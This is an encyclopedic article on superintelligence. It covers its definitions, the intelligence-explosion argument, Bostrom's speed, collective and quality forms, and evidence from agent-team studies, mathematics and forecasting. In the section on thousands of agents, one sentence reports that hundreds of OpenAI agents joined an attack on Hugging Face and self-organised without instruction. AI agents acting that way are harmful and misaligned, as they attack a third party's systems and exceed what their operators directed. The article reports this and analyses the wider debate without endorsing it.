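# Superintelligence: its forms, and the arguments for and against its near-term arrival

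## What superintelligence means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. It could in principle be biological, such as a human brain enhanced through drugs or genetic selection, but nearly everyone who uses the word today means artificial intelligence (AI). A machine might reach that level by thinking much faster than people do, by combining a great many smaller minds, or by thinking better.

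The idea of superintelligence is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it interested only a few mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists. It now appears in the plans of AI companies, in petitions and in legislation proposed in the US Congress. Two arguments shape most expectations of it. The first is that AI able to do AI research would improve its successors at an accelerating pace and quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The second is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would not automatically want what people want. Both arguments have serious critics, some of whom doubt that "far more intelligent than humans" describes anything definite.

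### Three definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would outperform every individual person, including the cleverest, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that fits the definition must design machines better than any human engineer. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from this point.

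Most writers now use a later definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". The definition covers machines, enhanced brains and well-organised groups. "Virtually all" permits exceptions, so a system could still qualify if it were mediocre in a few domains. Strictly, AI research could be one of them, although it would be strange for a system to outdo people at nearly everything else and fail at that.

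The phrase "of humans" does not specify which humans, but Bostrom is stricter elsewhere. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom's warnings, quotes a version that uses "the best current human minds" as the standard, and says Bostrom concedes that it is vague. A 1997 definition by Bostrom, which the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* reproduces, also uses the best human brains as the standard and includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel. A machine that was only very good at examinations would therefore not qualify.

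The third definition comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition whose introductory text describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, launched the petition in October 2025, and it has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the initial signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Sixty years earlier, Good had opened his paper with the opposite recommendation, because he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent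 machine early.

None of the three definitions quantifies the margin. The petition's "significantly" is arguably weaker than Good's "far" or Bostrom's "greatly", so a system that was clearly but modestly better than the best people at nearly everything might fall under the petition's ban without meeting the other two definitions.

A larger difference comes from the phrase "all humans", which could mean each human individually or all of them working together. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people combined "would certainly count", which leaves open whether lesser systems would count too. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit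 that studies risks from advanced AI, set the threshold at the collective level, writing of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole.

The gap between these two standards is wide. A machine could outdo any single physicist and still achieve much less than the world's physicists do together, with their division of labour, their laboratories and their checking of one another's work. Predictions that a superintelligence could overpower humanity usually need the higher standard, but meeting the lower one might lead to it fairly soon. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay published five years before the book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) pointed out that artificial minds are easy to copy and that each copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. Copies of a machine that outdid any single physicist could therefore outdo the whole profession if there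 were enough computers to run them and they worked well together, though both conditions are open to dispute.

Companies and governments now also use the word loosely for AI that already exists. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gives the new term the old one's legal meaning (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). That meaning is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under the new name on the same day, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

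### Chess engines, AGI and superintelligence

Machines have beaten people at particular mental tasks for a long time. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* dates the dominance of chess computers over human players from that match, and calls this superhuman intelligence. It is still a long way from superintelligence, because a modern chess engine would beat every person alive at chess but could not read a newspaper report.

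A chess engine is a narrow superhuman system: it is better than every human in a single domain and has no comparable ability outside it. Wilks argues that Bostrom's definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow areas "from arithmetic to chess". Under a definition that required superiority in only one area, a pocket calculator would be a superintelligence.

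Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers disagree about how capable those humans should be. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, sets a demanding standard. It combines the ten most competent people the reader knows of, among them scientists, engineers, executives and writers, into one tireless worker who speaks 100 languages and costs less than the minimum wage. No actual person has that range, but the composite worker need not be better than the best human in any given field, so it would not meet Bostrom's standard for superintelligence, which is performance well above the human level in nearly every domain. The chapter's own minimum for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert and run at 100 times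 human speed.

In practice, the line between AGI and superintelligence may be hard to find. Computers already calculate faster than people and store far more than people can remember. A machine that caught up with humans at what humans do best would by then be well ahead of them at many other things, so it might never be just "human-level". The term is still useful as a rough marker, and the argument about what happens after human-level AI depends on it.

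### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes more to developing the next system. Some people reserve the term for AI that improves without any human involvement, which is how CBS News explains it. The wider sense is more useful for following the debate because it covers intermediate cases. For example, a model might write some of the code and run some of the experiments for its successor while human researchers choose the direction, and the successor might then take over more of the work.

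This loop won't necessarily speed up. Each improvement makes the next system a better researcher, but it may also use up the easy discoveries. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the systems get better at research, progress slows even though each system still improves on the last.

In an intelligence explosion, the loop accelerates enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Accounts differ on how fast this would happen. In a scenario Bostrom sketched in 2009, a machine that is easy to modify (a "seed AI") builds a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle takes less time than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Muehlhauser and Salamon required only that human-level AI lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity. In September 2026, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder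 of Anthropic published a paper on the subject through a Cambridge University programme. According to Key4biz, an Italian trade publication, the paper treats an explosion as a serious possibility that governments should prepare for, without calling it inevitable.

Superintelligence is distinct from an intelligence explosion, and either could occur without the other. Steady progress over several decades could produce superintelligence without an explosion. An explosion could begin but run out of chips, electricity or good ideas before any system far exceeded human ability.

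### Two measures of AI progress

Debates about the speed of AI progress often rely on two measurements. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI computes it from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The calculation estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. The index is mainly useful for comparing models and for seeing whether progress is speeding up, because its points are not percentages or IQ points and no score marks human level.

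The second is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. Models generally fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes. Its horizon would be shorter at an 80% success rate.

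Neither measurement can detect superintelligence directly. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so it is of little use for tasks that no person can do. Similarly, the ECI cannot measure further improvement once a model gets nearly everything right on the available benchmarks. Both can show how fast AI is approaching skilled human performance on the kinds of work in the tests, but the tests may leave out important kinds of work. A model that does well on self-contained software tasks, for example, may do worse in a job with unclear aims and slow feedback.

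### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that they "believe in superintelligence" might mean any of the following:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and the concept is coherent.
2. Superintelligence would follow quickly once human-level AI existed.
3. Superintelligence is near.

Bostrom's 2009 essay accepts the first two claims but not the third. In support of the first, he argued that human brain power is not a fixed constant of nature, that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and that machines might also have better architectures and learning algorithms. On the second, he wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be much quicker than the road to human-level AI, however long that took. He presented an intelligence explosion as one way this could happen and allowed for a more gradual transition.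 But he wrote that the prospect of human-level AI "does not seem imminent", and he thought nobody was in a position to know whether it would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries.

Other combinations are consistent too. A person might think that AI is already close to human level and improving steadily, and so expect superintelligence fairly soon without expecting an explosion. Someone else might reject the first claim because they see intelligence as a bundle of separate skills with no common scale. The other two claims then do not arise in the form Bostrom gave them, but that person could still expect AI to become extremely powerful.

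The claims also need different evidence. The speeds of neurons and transistors are evidence about what is possible, but they provide almost no evidence about when superintelligence might arrive. The ECI and the time horizon are mostly evidence about the third claim. They help with the second only if the pace they record can be traced to AI's own contribution to the research, since larger budgets and more chips would also raise both measures.

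Much public disagreement concerns only the third claim. In the same CBS News article, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says that current systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans", while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years. If Mitchell is right, an early date is less likely. The second claim could still be true, because it concerns what would happen after human-level AI arrived, even if that took another century.

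## Speed and collective superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes three forms a superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing person, organisation or machine. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

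Speed and numbers are easier to reason about than quality, because one can start with a mind of roughly human ability and work out what changes when it runs faster or works with a million others. Some of this can already be tested, because developers now run AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) in groups of up to about 10,000.

### A faster mind

Bostrom's case for speed starts with hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at no more than about 120 metres a second. Electronic components can exchange signals at the speed of light, which *Superintelligence 5* puts at about two million times faster.

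These ratios don't translate directly into thinking speed. A processor cycle accomplishes much less than the firing of a neuron, which responds to thousands of inputs, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. A computer might therefore need an enormous number of operations to reproduce one second of human thought. The comparison shows that biology is far from the physical limit, but the speed of a digital mind would depend on how much computation human-level thinking takes and how many chips are available.

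Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed equal more than five years of nonstop work, so the thesis estimate is about right. At a million times human speed, the emulation could do roughly a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

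The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. At 10,000 times human speed, a teacup falling from a table, one of Bostrom's illustrations, would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor. At a million times human speed, a light-speed signal to the other side of the Earth would seem to take about 18 hours. Fast minds might therefore prefer to work in virtual environments or with very small machines, and deal mainly with other fast minds nearby.

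Speed helps most with long tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as proving a theorem or finding a fault in a large program. Adding people shortens these tasks very little. *Superintelligence 5* points out that even for an ordinary task, such as finding a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed would take a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one.

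### Amdahl's law

Very few projects consist entirely of thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, in an argument about how much a computer gains from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a project needs 90 weeks of reading, design and calculation and 10 weeks of growing cells in a laboratory, a mind that works 100 times faster finishes the first 90 weeks of work in less than one. The cells still need their 10 weeks, so the project takes 10.9 weeks instead of 100, an overall speed-up of about 9. A mind a million times faster than the original would shorten the project by less than one more week. However fast the thinking gets, the project can never run more than 10 times faster.

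In biology and materials science, the slow part is usually a physical process, such as cells dividing or patients recovering. AI research has similar delays during training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and it doesn't finish sooner if the researcher waiting for it thinks faster. Most projects also involve waiting for people to approve a budget, deliver equipment or answer a question.

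However, the law assumes that a project's mix of tasks is fixed, and a fast mind would probably change it. It could spend what felt like years choosing the most informative experiment, replace some laboratory work with simulation, or prepare for every possible result in advance. It could also run experiments side by side that a human team would run one after another. If such changes cut the laboratory time in the example from ten weeks to two, the limit would rise from 10 to 50. The law is best used as a reminder to ask which parts of a job would stay slow, since it can't show by itself that they would have to.

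### Fifty times a human's weekly work

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI is close to matching the best human AI researchers and that progress will then speed up dramatically. In a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, he writes that current AIs already work at about 10 times human speed and that an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends. He concludes that each one would do roughly 50 times as much work in a calendar week as a human researcher.

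A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a standard 40-hour working week, and multiplying by 10 gives 42. The ratio reaches 50 if the person averages about 34 hours a week, which is reasonable once holidays are taken off. For a researcher who works 60 hours a week, it falls to 28. So 50 is in the right range as an estimate of working time, if the factor of 10 applies to the whole job and an hour of the machine's work is as good as an hour of the person's.

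Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a project spends waiting. If only 2% of a project's duration can't be accelerated, doing everything else 50 times faster makes the whole project about 25 times faster. If half the duration is spent waiting for training runs, the project goes less than twice as fast. Being able to work through nights and weekends also adds less than it seems to, because researchers can already start a training run on Friday evening and read the result on Monday.

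One reply is that Patel's figure concerns weekly work, not the duration of a project. An automated researcher could switch among dozens of projects and always have something to do. But each project would need its own experiments, and running fifty times as many would require far more chips or much smaller experiments. The available computing power, or compute, might then limit the pace of research (a later section discusses this limit). There is already some evidence that AI use can grow much faster than the number of experiments. According to the futurist Ramez Naam's 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. (Tokens are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) Tokens are a poor measure of research effort, since many go into routine coding, but the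 difference between the two increases is very large.

The estimate also leaves out parts of research that are hard to count, such as choosing the problem and judging whether a result means anything. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work and care little about theory for its own sake. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he responds to Cindy Wu's criticism that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game. He answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That seems a fair answer for improvements to known training methods, but it is less convincing for a new method whose benefits only appear in a full-sized training run, where the wait for results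 is longest.

"50 times the work" looks defensible as a rough ceiling on the labour that one automated researcher could supply. It does not imply that research would progress 50 times faster, but a much smaller gain could still be very large by historical standards.

### Many minds

Bostrom counts a group as a collective superintelligence only if it outperforms every existing mind and organisation by a wide margin across many very general domains. He thinks a better format for scientific conferences would come nowhere near this, nor would a 50% larger world population. A group can improve by adding members or by organising its existing members better, and it does best on problems that split into parts that different members can solve and check separately.

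Digital minds would have several advantages over people in forming such groups. They are easy to copy, whereas it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a human engineer. Bostrom expects copies to share the same goals, which would remove much of the friction in human organisations. Some kinds of AI could also share memories, so all members would know whatever one of them learned.

Current AI agents have only part of this last advantage. Copies of a model start with identical training, but an agent that discovers something during a task has to write it down for the others, much as a person would. The message will leave out some context and take effort to read.

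*Superintelligence 5* goes further and suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. A sufficiently fast mind could do each member's work in turn, without having to explain itself to colleagues. One objection is that groups combine different people's knowledge and approaches. The guide's answer is that a fast mind could also vary its approach between attempts. Large groups are also slow. A supermarket chain's employee can stop a shoplifter as quickly as anyone, but the chain may need months to work out a better policy on theft.

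At present, collective superintelligence is easier to build than speed superintelligence, although the comparison between them assumes they are equally easy. A company can run ten times as many agents by renting ten times as many chips, but it can't make one agent think ten times faster that way. Extra computing power therefore tends to go toward running more agents, so it matters how well they work together.

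### Experiments on teams of AI agents

The most careful comparison so far comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organisation. Sometimes a single agent did the job alone. Otherwise a team of up to four agents worked in one of four ways:

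- in isolation, with a final step that merely joined their answers together
- under a coordinator that divided the work and checked the results
- by debating with one another as equals
- in a hybrid, with both a coordinator and direct contact between members

Prompts, tools and the total computing budget stayed the same, so a team could not win simply by using more computation. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team.

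| Tasks | Single agent | Isolated team | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching across websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%, but results varied hugely. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. Minecraft tasks are sequential, since each action changes the materials available for the next. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research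 the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

Such duplication was common. Kim and colleagues measured a 41% to 50% overlap between team members' work, based partly on how similar their outputs were. Teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 180 combinations, single agents completed about three times as many tasks per token as coordinated teams, according to the news site The Decoder in *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*.

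The Decoder also reported that errors compound up to 17 times faster in teams that share no information. That figure is an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that teams failed at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Mistakes passed from one agent to another, and a coordinator that checked the work caught some of them, but the effect on final results was modest.

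The researchers also propose, as a rule of thumb, that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, extra agents tend to do more harm than good. The rule has exceptions even in their own data. In office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, teams of equals improved on it by about 6%. Two of the task sets contributed only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there may be due to chance.

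Stanford researchers reached a similar conclusion with four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, a single agent with the same computing budget almost always did at least as well as any of five kinds of team. The researchers attribute this to handoffs between agents, each of which can lose information. Teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, because dividing the material helped the agents filter out the noise.

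Equal budgets are the right design for testing whether teamwork itself helps. They are less informative about collective superintelligence, which would come from adding computing power rather than dividing a fixed amount. A company with spare chips might be willing to use six times as many tokens to get an answer sooner.

Studies that vary the number of agents in a group have found other limits. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, then rose as coordination took more of the effort, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the software. In a study at NTT Research and Harvard, each agent in a group saw part of a national flag, and the agents then had to agree on the country. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the work,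 the best group size was 16. Smaller groups gathered too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

The same researchers found that teams of different AI models did better than teams built from a single model, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*. This complicates the argument from copying, because a million copies of the best available researcher would do a million times the work but would tend to share the same blind spots.

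### Thousands of agents

None of these experiments resembles what OpenAI did in 2026. In September the company announced that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work if an agent does as much in an hour as a person does. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had organised themselves into teams without being told to.

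Training may explain part of the difference. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards joint success. The 2025 models that Kim and colleagues studied worked in structures the researchers had designed. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the writer, who teaches management, says he had expected agents to need carefully designed organisations, as companies do. He now thinks he was wrong, because models can learn to organise themselves.

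Naam is more sceptical about large numbers of agents. He argues that parallel agents mostly make AI faster and do much less to help it solve harder problems. His essay compares different rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output as the one before. Naam thinks the best evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse.

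Theories of an intelligence explosion usually assume much more. In one model he cites, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

If Naam is right about the returns, a billion copies of a current model would achieve far less than their number suggests. But he extrapolates to a billion agents from curves plotted for around a hundred, and he admits that the data are thin and that the returns may change as agents get better at dividing up problems. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't settle the matter because, as Naam says, a count of agents shows only how many were running. Finding out what the rest contributed would require runs with a hundred or a thousand agents on the same problem. For now, there is good evidence that teams help with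 work that divides cleanly, but weak evidence about how much adding agents helps with problems that don't.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom defines a superintelligence's direct reach as the tasks it can do itself. Its indirect reach also covers whatever it could do after inventing the necessary technology, which could include other kinds of mind. The forms differ in direct reach. A fast mind is better suited to long sequences of steps, and a large group is better suited to problems that divide easily or need many kinds of expertise. Bostrom gives no fixed ranking of the two, because the outcome would depend on how fast the mind was and how large and well organised the group was.

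Bostrom argues that all the forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A mind running a million times faster than a human mind could spend what felt like centuries studying intelligence, then design a better mind or a well-organised society of copies. A collective could divide the same research among its members and develop the chips that a faster mind would need.

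The claim that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the others is weaker than it sounds, because it sets no time limit. Bostrom points out that present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build a superintelligence of any kind. He expects an existing superintelligence to get to the other forms faster than people will get to their first. How much faster would depend partly on the delays that Amdahl's law describes, which quicker thinking can't remove, such as the years it takes to build a new chip factory.

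The argument also requires that minds of human quality can discover how to build better ones if they have enough time or enough colleagues. The crucial ideas might be beyond such minds, however many there are. Evolution is some evidence against this, because it produced human brains from much simpler ones without any understanding. A fast mind or a large collective could fall back on the same method of trying many designs and keeping what works, although evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet.

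## Quality superintelligence and the room above human ability

When people call a future machine smarter than us, they usually mean Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence. Such a mind could do intellectual work that no number of people could do in practice. Bostrom admits that the idea is unclear, partly because nobody has encountered a mind well above the top of the human range. He therefore starts his comparisons from minds that lack something most people have.

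### Elephants, chimpanzees and missing talents

Other animals have no complex language, make simple tools at best, and are poor at long-term planning and abstract reasoning. Bostrom argues that neither speed nor numbers can fully explain why. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins, yet none of these animals has developed abilities like ours. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of those abilities in full. He concludes that much of the difference comes from how human brains are built. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

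The hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than they seem, because even an isolated band inherits its language and tools from thousands of earlier generations. The trained chimpanzees are better evidence, because their trainers offer them part of that inheritance and they can use very little of it.

Bostrom also compares us with people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum a simple tune, although most of their other abilities are normal. Some autistic people have great difficulty with social reasoning but none with other kinds. Such cases suggest that some talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as general brainpower. There might then be useful talents that no human has, because evolution never produced the circuits for them. Bostrom thinks a new set of circuits as valuable as those for language would make us superintelligent.

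This shows that a mind can lack a talent without noticing much else wrong, but it doesn't show that there are more talents to gain. Language might have been the last major one. Bostrom offers one concrete candidate, a larger working memory. People can hold only about four or five items in mind at once, so they have to work through a complicated relationship piece by piece. A machine that held thousands of items might grasp the whole relationship at once.

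Quality superintelligence would be needed for problems that nobody can split into parts and check separately. Bostrom's example is Marcel Proust's novel *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote and which an office full of hack writers probably couldn't have produced. He suspects that some scientific breakthroughs are similar, and that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it. He also imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population and some 700,000 living geniuses as able as Newton or Einstein. Even that population might fail to solve some problems unless its members first found a way to make themselves, or something else, more intelligent.

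### Is quality only speed?

One objection is that quality superintelligence is just speed superintelligence. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. This Turing machine can calculate anything a computer can, and so can a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time. If a quality superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle carry out its steps by hand and get the same answers, only more slowly.

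The premise is true, and it rules out a digital mind whose answers no human could reach by any procedure. But an answer that a human could reach in principle may take far too long in practice. If the program needs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word it writes, a person who does one operation a second would need about 32,000 years per word, and more than three million years for a reply of 100 words. Someone who thought a million times faster would still need about three years for the same reply.

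The person would also have to obtain the program. Without it, the only method certain to find the answer might be to try everything. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) explains that within a fixed formal system, a mechanical search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of a statement if one exists, but the search is usually hopelessly slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 different texts of 1,000 characters, and searching a million times faster reduces the exponent by only six.

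Carrying out a program is also different from understanding what it does. Someone who worked through a chess engine's code by hand would play the engine's moves without knowing why they were good, and couldn't use the ideas behind them in another game, because the skill would be in the rules they were following.

So the objection is right about what is computable but wrong about what minds can do in practice. Bostrom makes the practical claim, that some problems are beyond the other two forms "for all practical purposes". The boundary is still blurry, because a very fast mind might discover better methods and catch up, and Bostrom allows that a speed superintelligence could perhaps solve some of the problems that would defeat a collective. One way to measure the difference in quality between two minds is by how much extra time the worse one would need to match the better one. Higher quality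 is only a convenience if that time is a few hours, but if it is longer than the age of the universe, calling the difference "only speed" is not very informative.

### Board games

How far a mind could rise above the human level depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than a careful human, because two careful players always draw. Chess is harder to judge. Engines beat every human, but they would do so even if the best humans were already 99% of the way to perfect play and the engines were slightly closer.

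Chess handicaps give a better idea of the gap. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that when computers first beat the human champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back in front. Engines can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect. Alexander puts a three-pawn handicap at about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so centuries of serious play had not brought people close to perfect play.

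Games suit AI unusually well because the rules are exact and a program can play millions of games against itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also see chess as a special case. They attribute chess engines' superiority to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas of life. They expect AI to surpass people by as wide a margin in relatively few real-world tasks.

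### Mathematics

Mathematics has no obvious ceiling. The results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence yet of AI doing intellectual work that people had tried and failed to do. On 6 October, OpenAI followed its Navier–Stokes announcement with 722 more manuscripts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Klainerman writes that the recent claims include work on four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

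It will take time to establish how much of this is correct. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes leaves little doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but complains that the company has left mathematicians to check the proofs, find the new ideas in them and work out what they imply.

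Klainerman calls the Navier–Stokes result technically impressive but thinks it teaches us little about real fluids. It concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and it constructs flows that "blow up", meaning that the solution stops being smooth after a finite time. He considers these flows highly unphysical and probably so unstable that a slight disturbance would destroy them, though nobody has shown this yet. He would rather know whether solutions stay smooth for all but a few exceptional starting conditions, a question he thinks is still far beyond both people and AI.

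Klainerman argues more broadly that mathematics advances through concepts more than through proofs. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, whereas Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI does well at settling questions that people have already formulated, using existing concepts and methods.

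If he is right, current systems are closer to speed and collective superintelligence in mathematics than to quality superintelligence. The Navier–Stokes effort fits that reading, since it took thousands of agents and the equivalent of centuries of labour. But solving a problem by brute effort doesn't show that a system can't form new concepts. Klainerman also asks what training objective could lead a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. One answer is that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, and humans discovered both anyway. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. If mathematicians chose to build on a definition or theory that came from a machine, that would be good evidence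 for Tsimerman's side.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect chess to be typical. In many other areas, they argue, the world is random enough that some error is unavoidable, and trained people are already close to the limit. They named two such areas and made a prediction about each, which is unusually easy to test for a claim about superintelligence:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
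- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

They also conceded that the predictions need some leeway, because a machine might gain a small advantage by avoiding well-known minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities and limited patience.

### Forecasting

The results available when they wrote this supported their view. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, between AI systems and professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won all four, although one of the gaps was small enough to be due to chance, and their lead was larger in the last contest than in the first. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

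In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its ForecastBench test. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, with people third and fourth.

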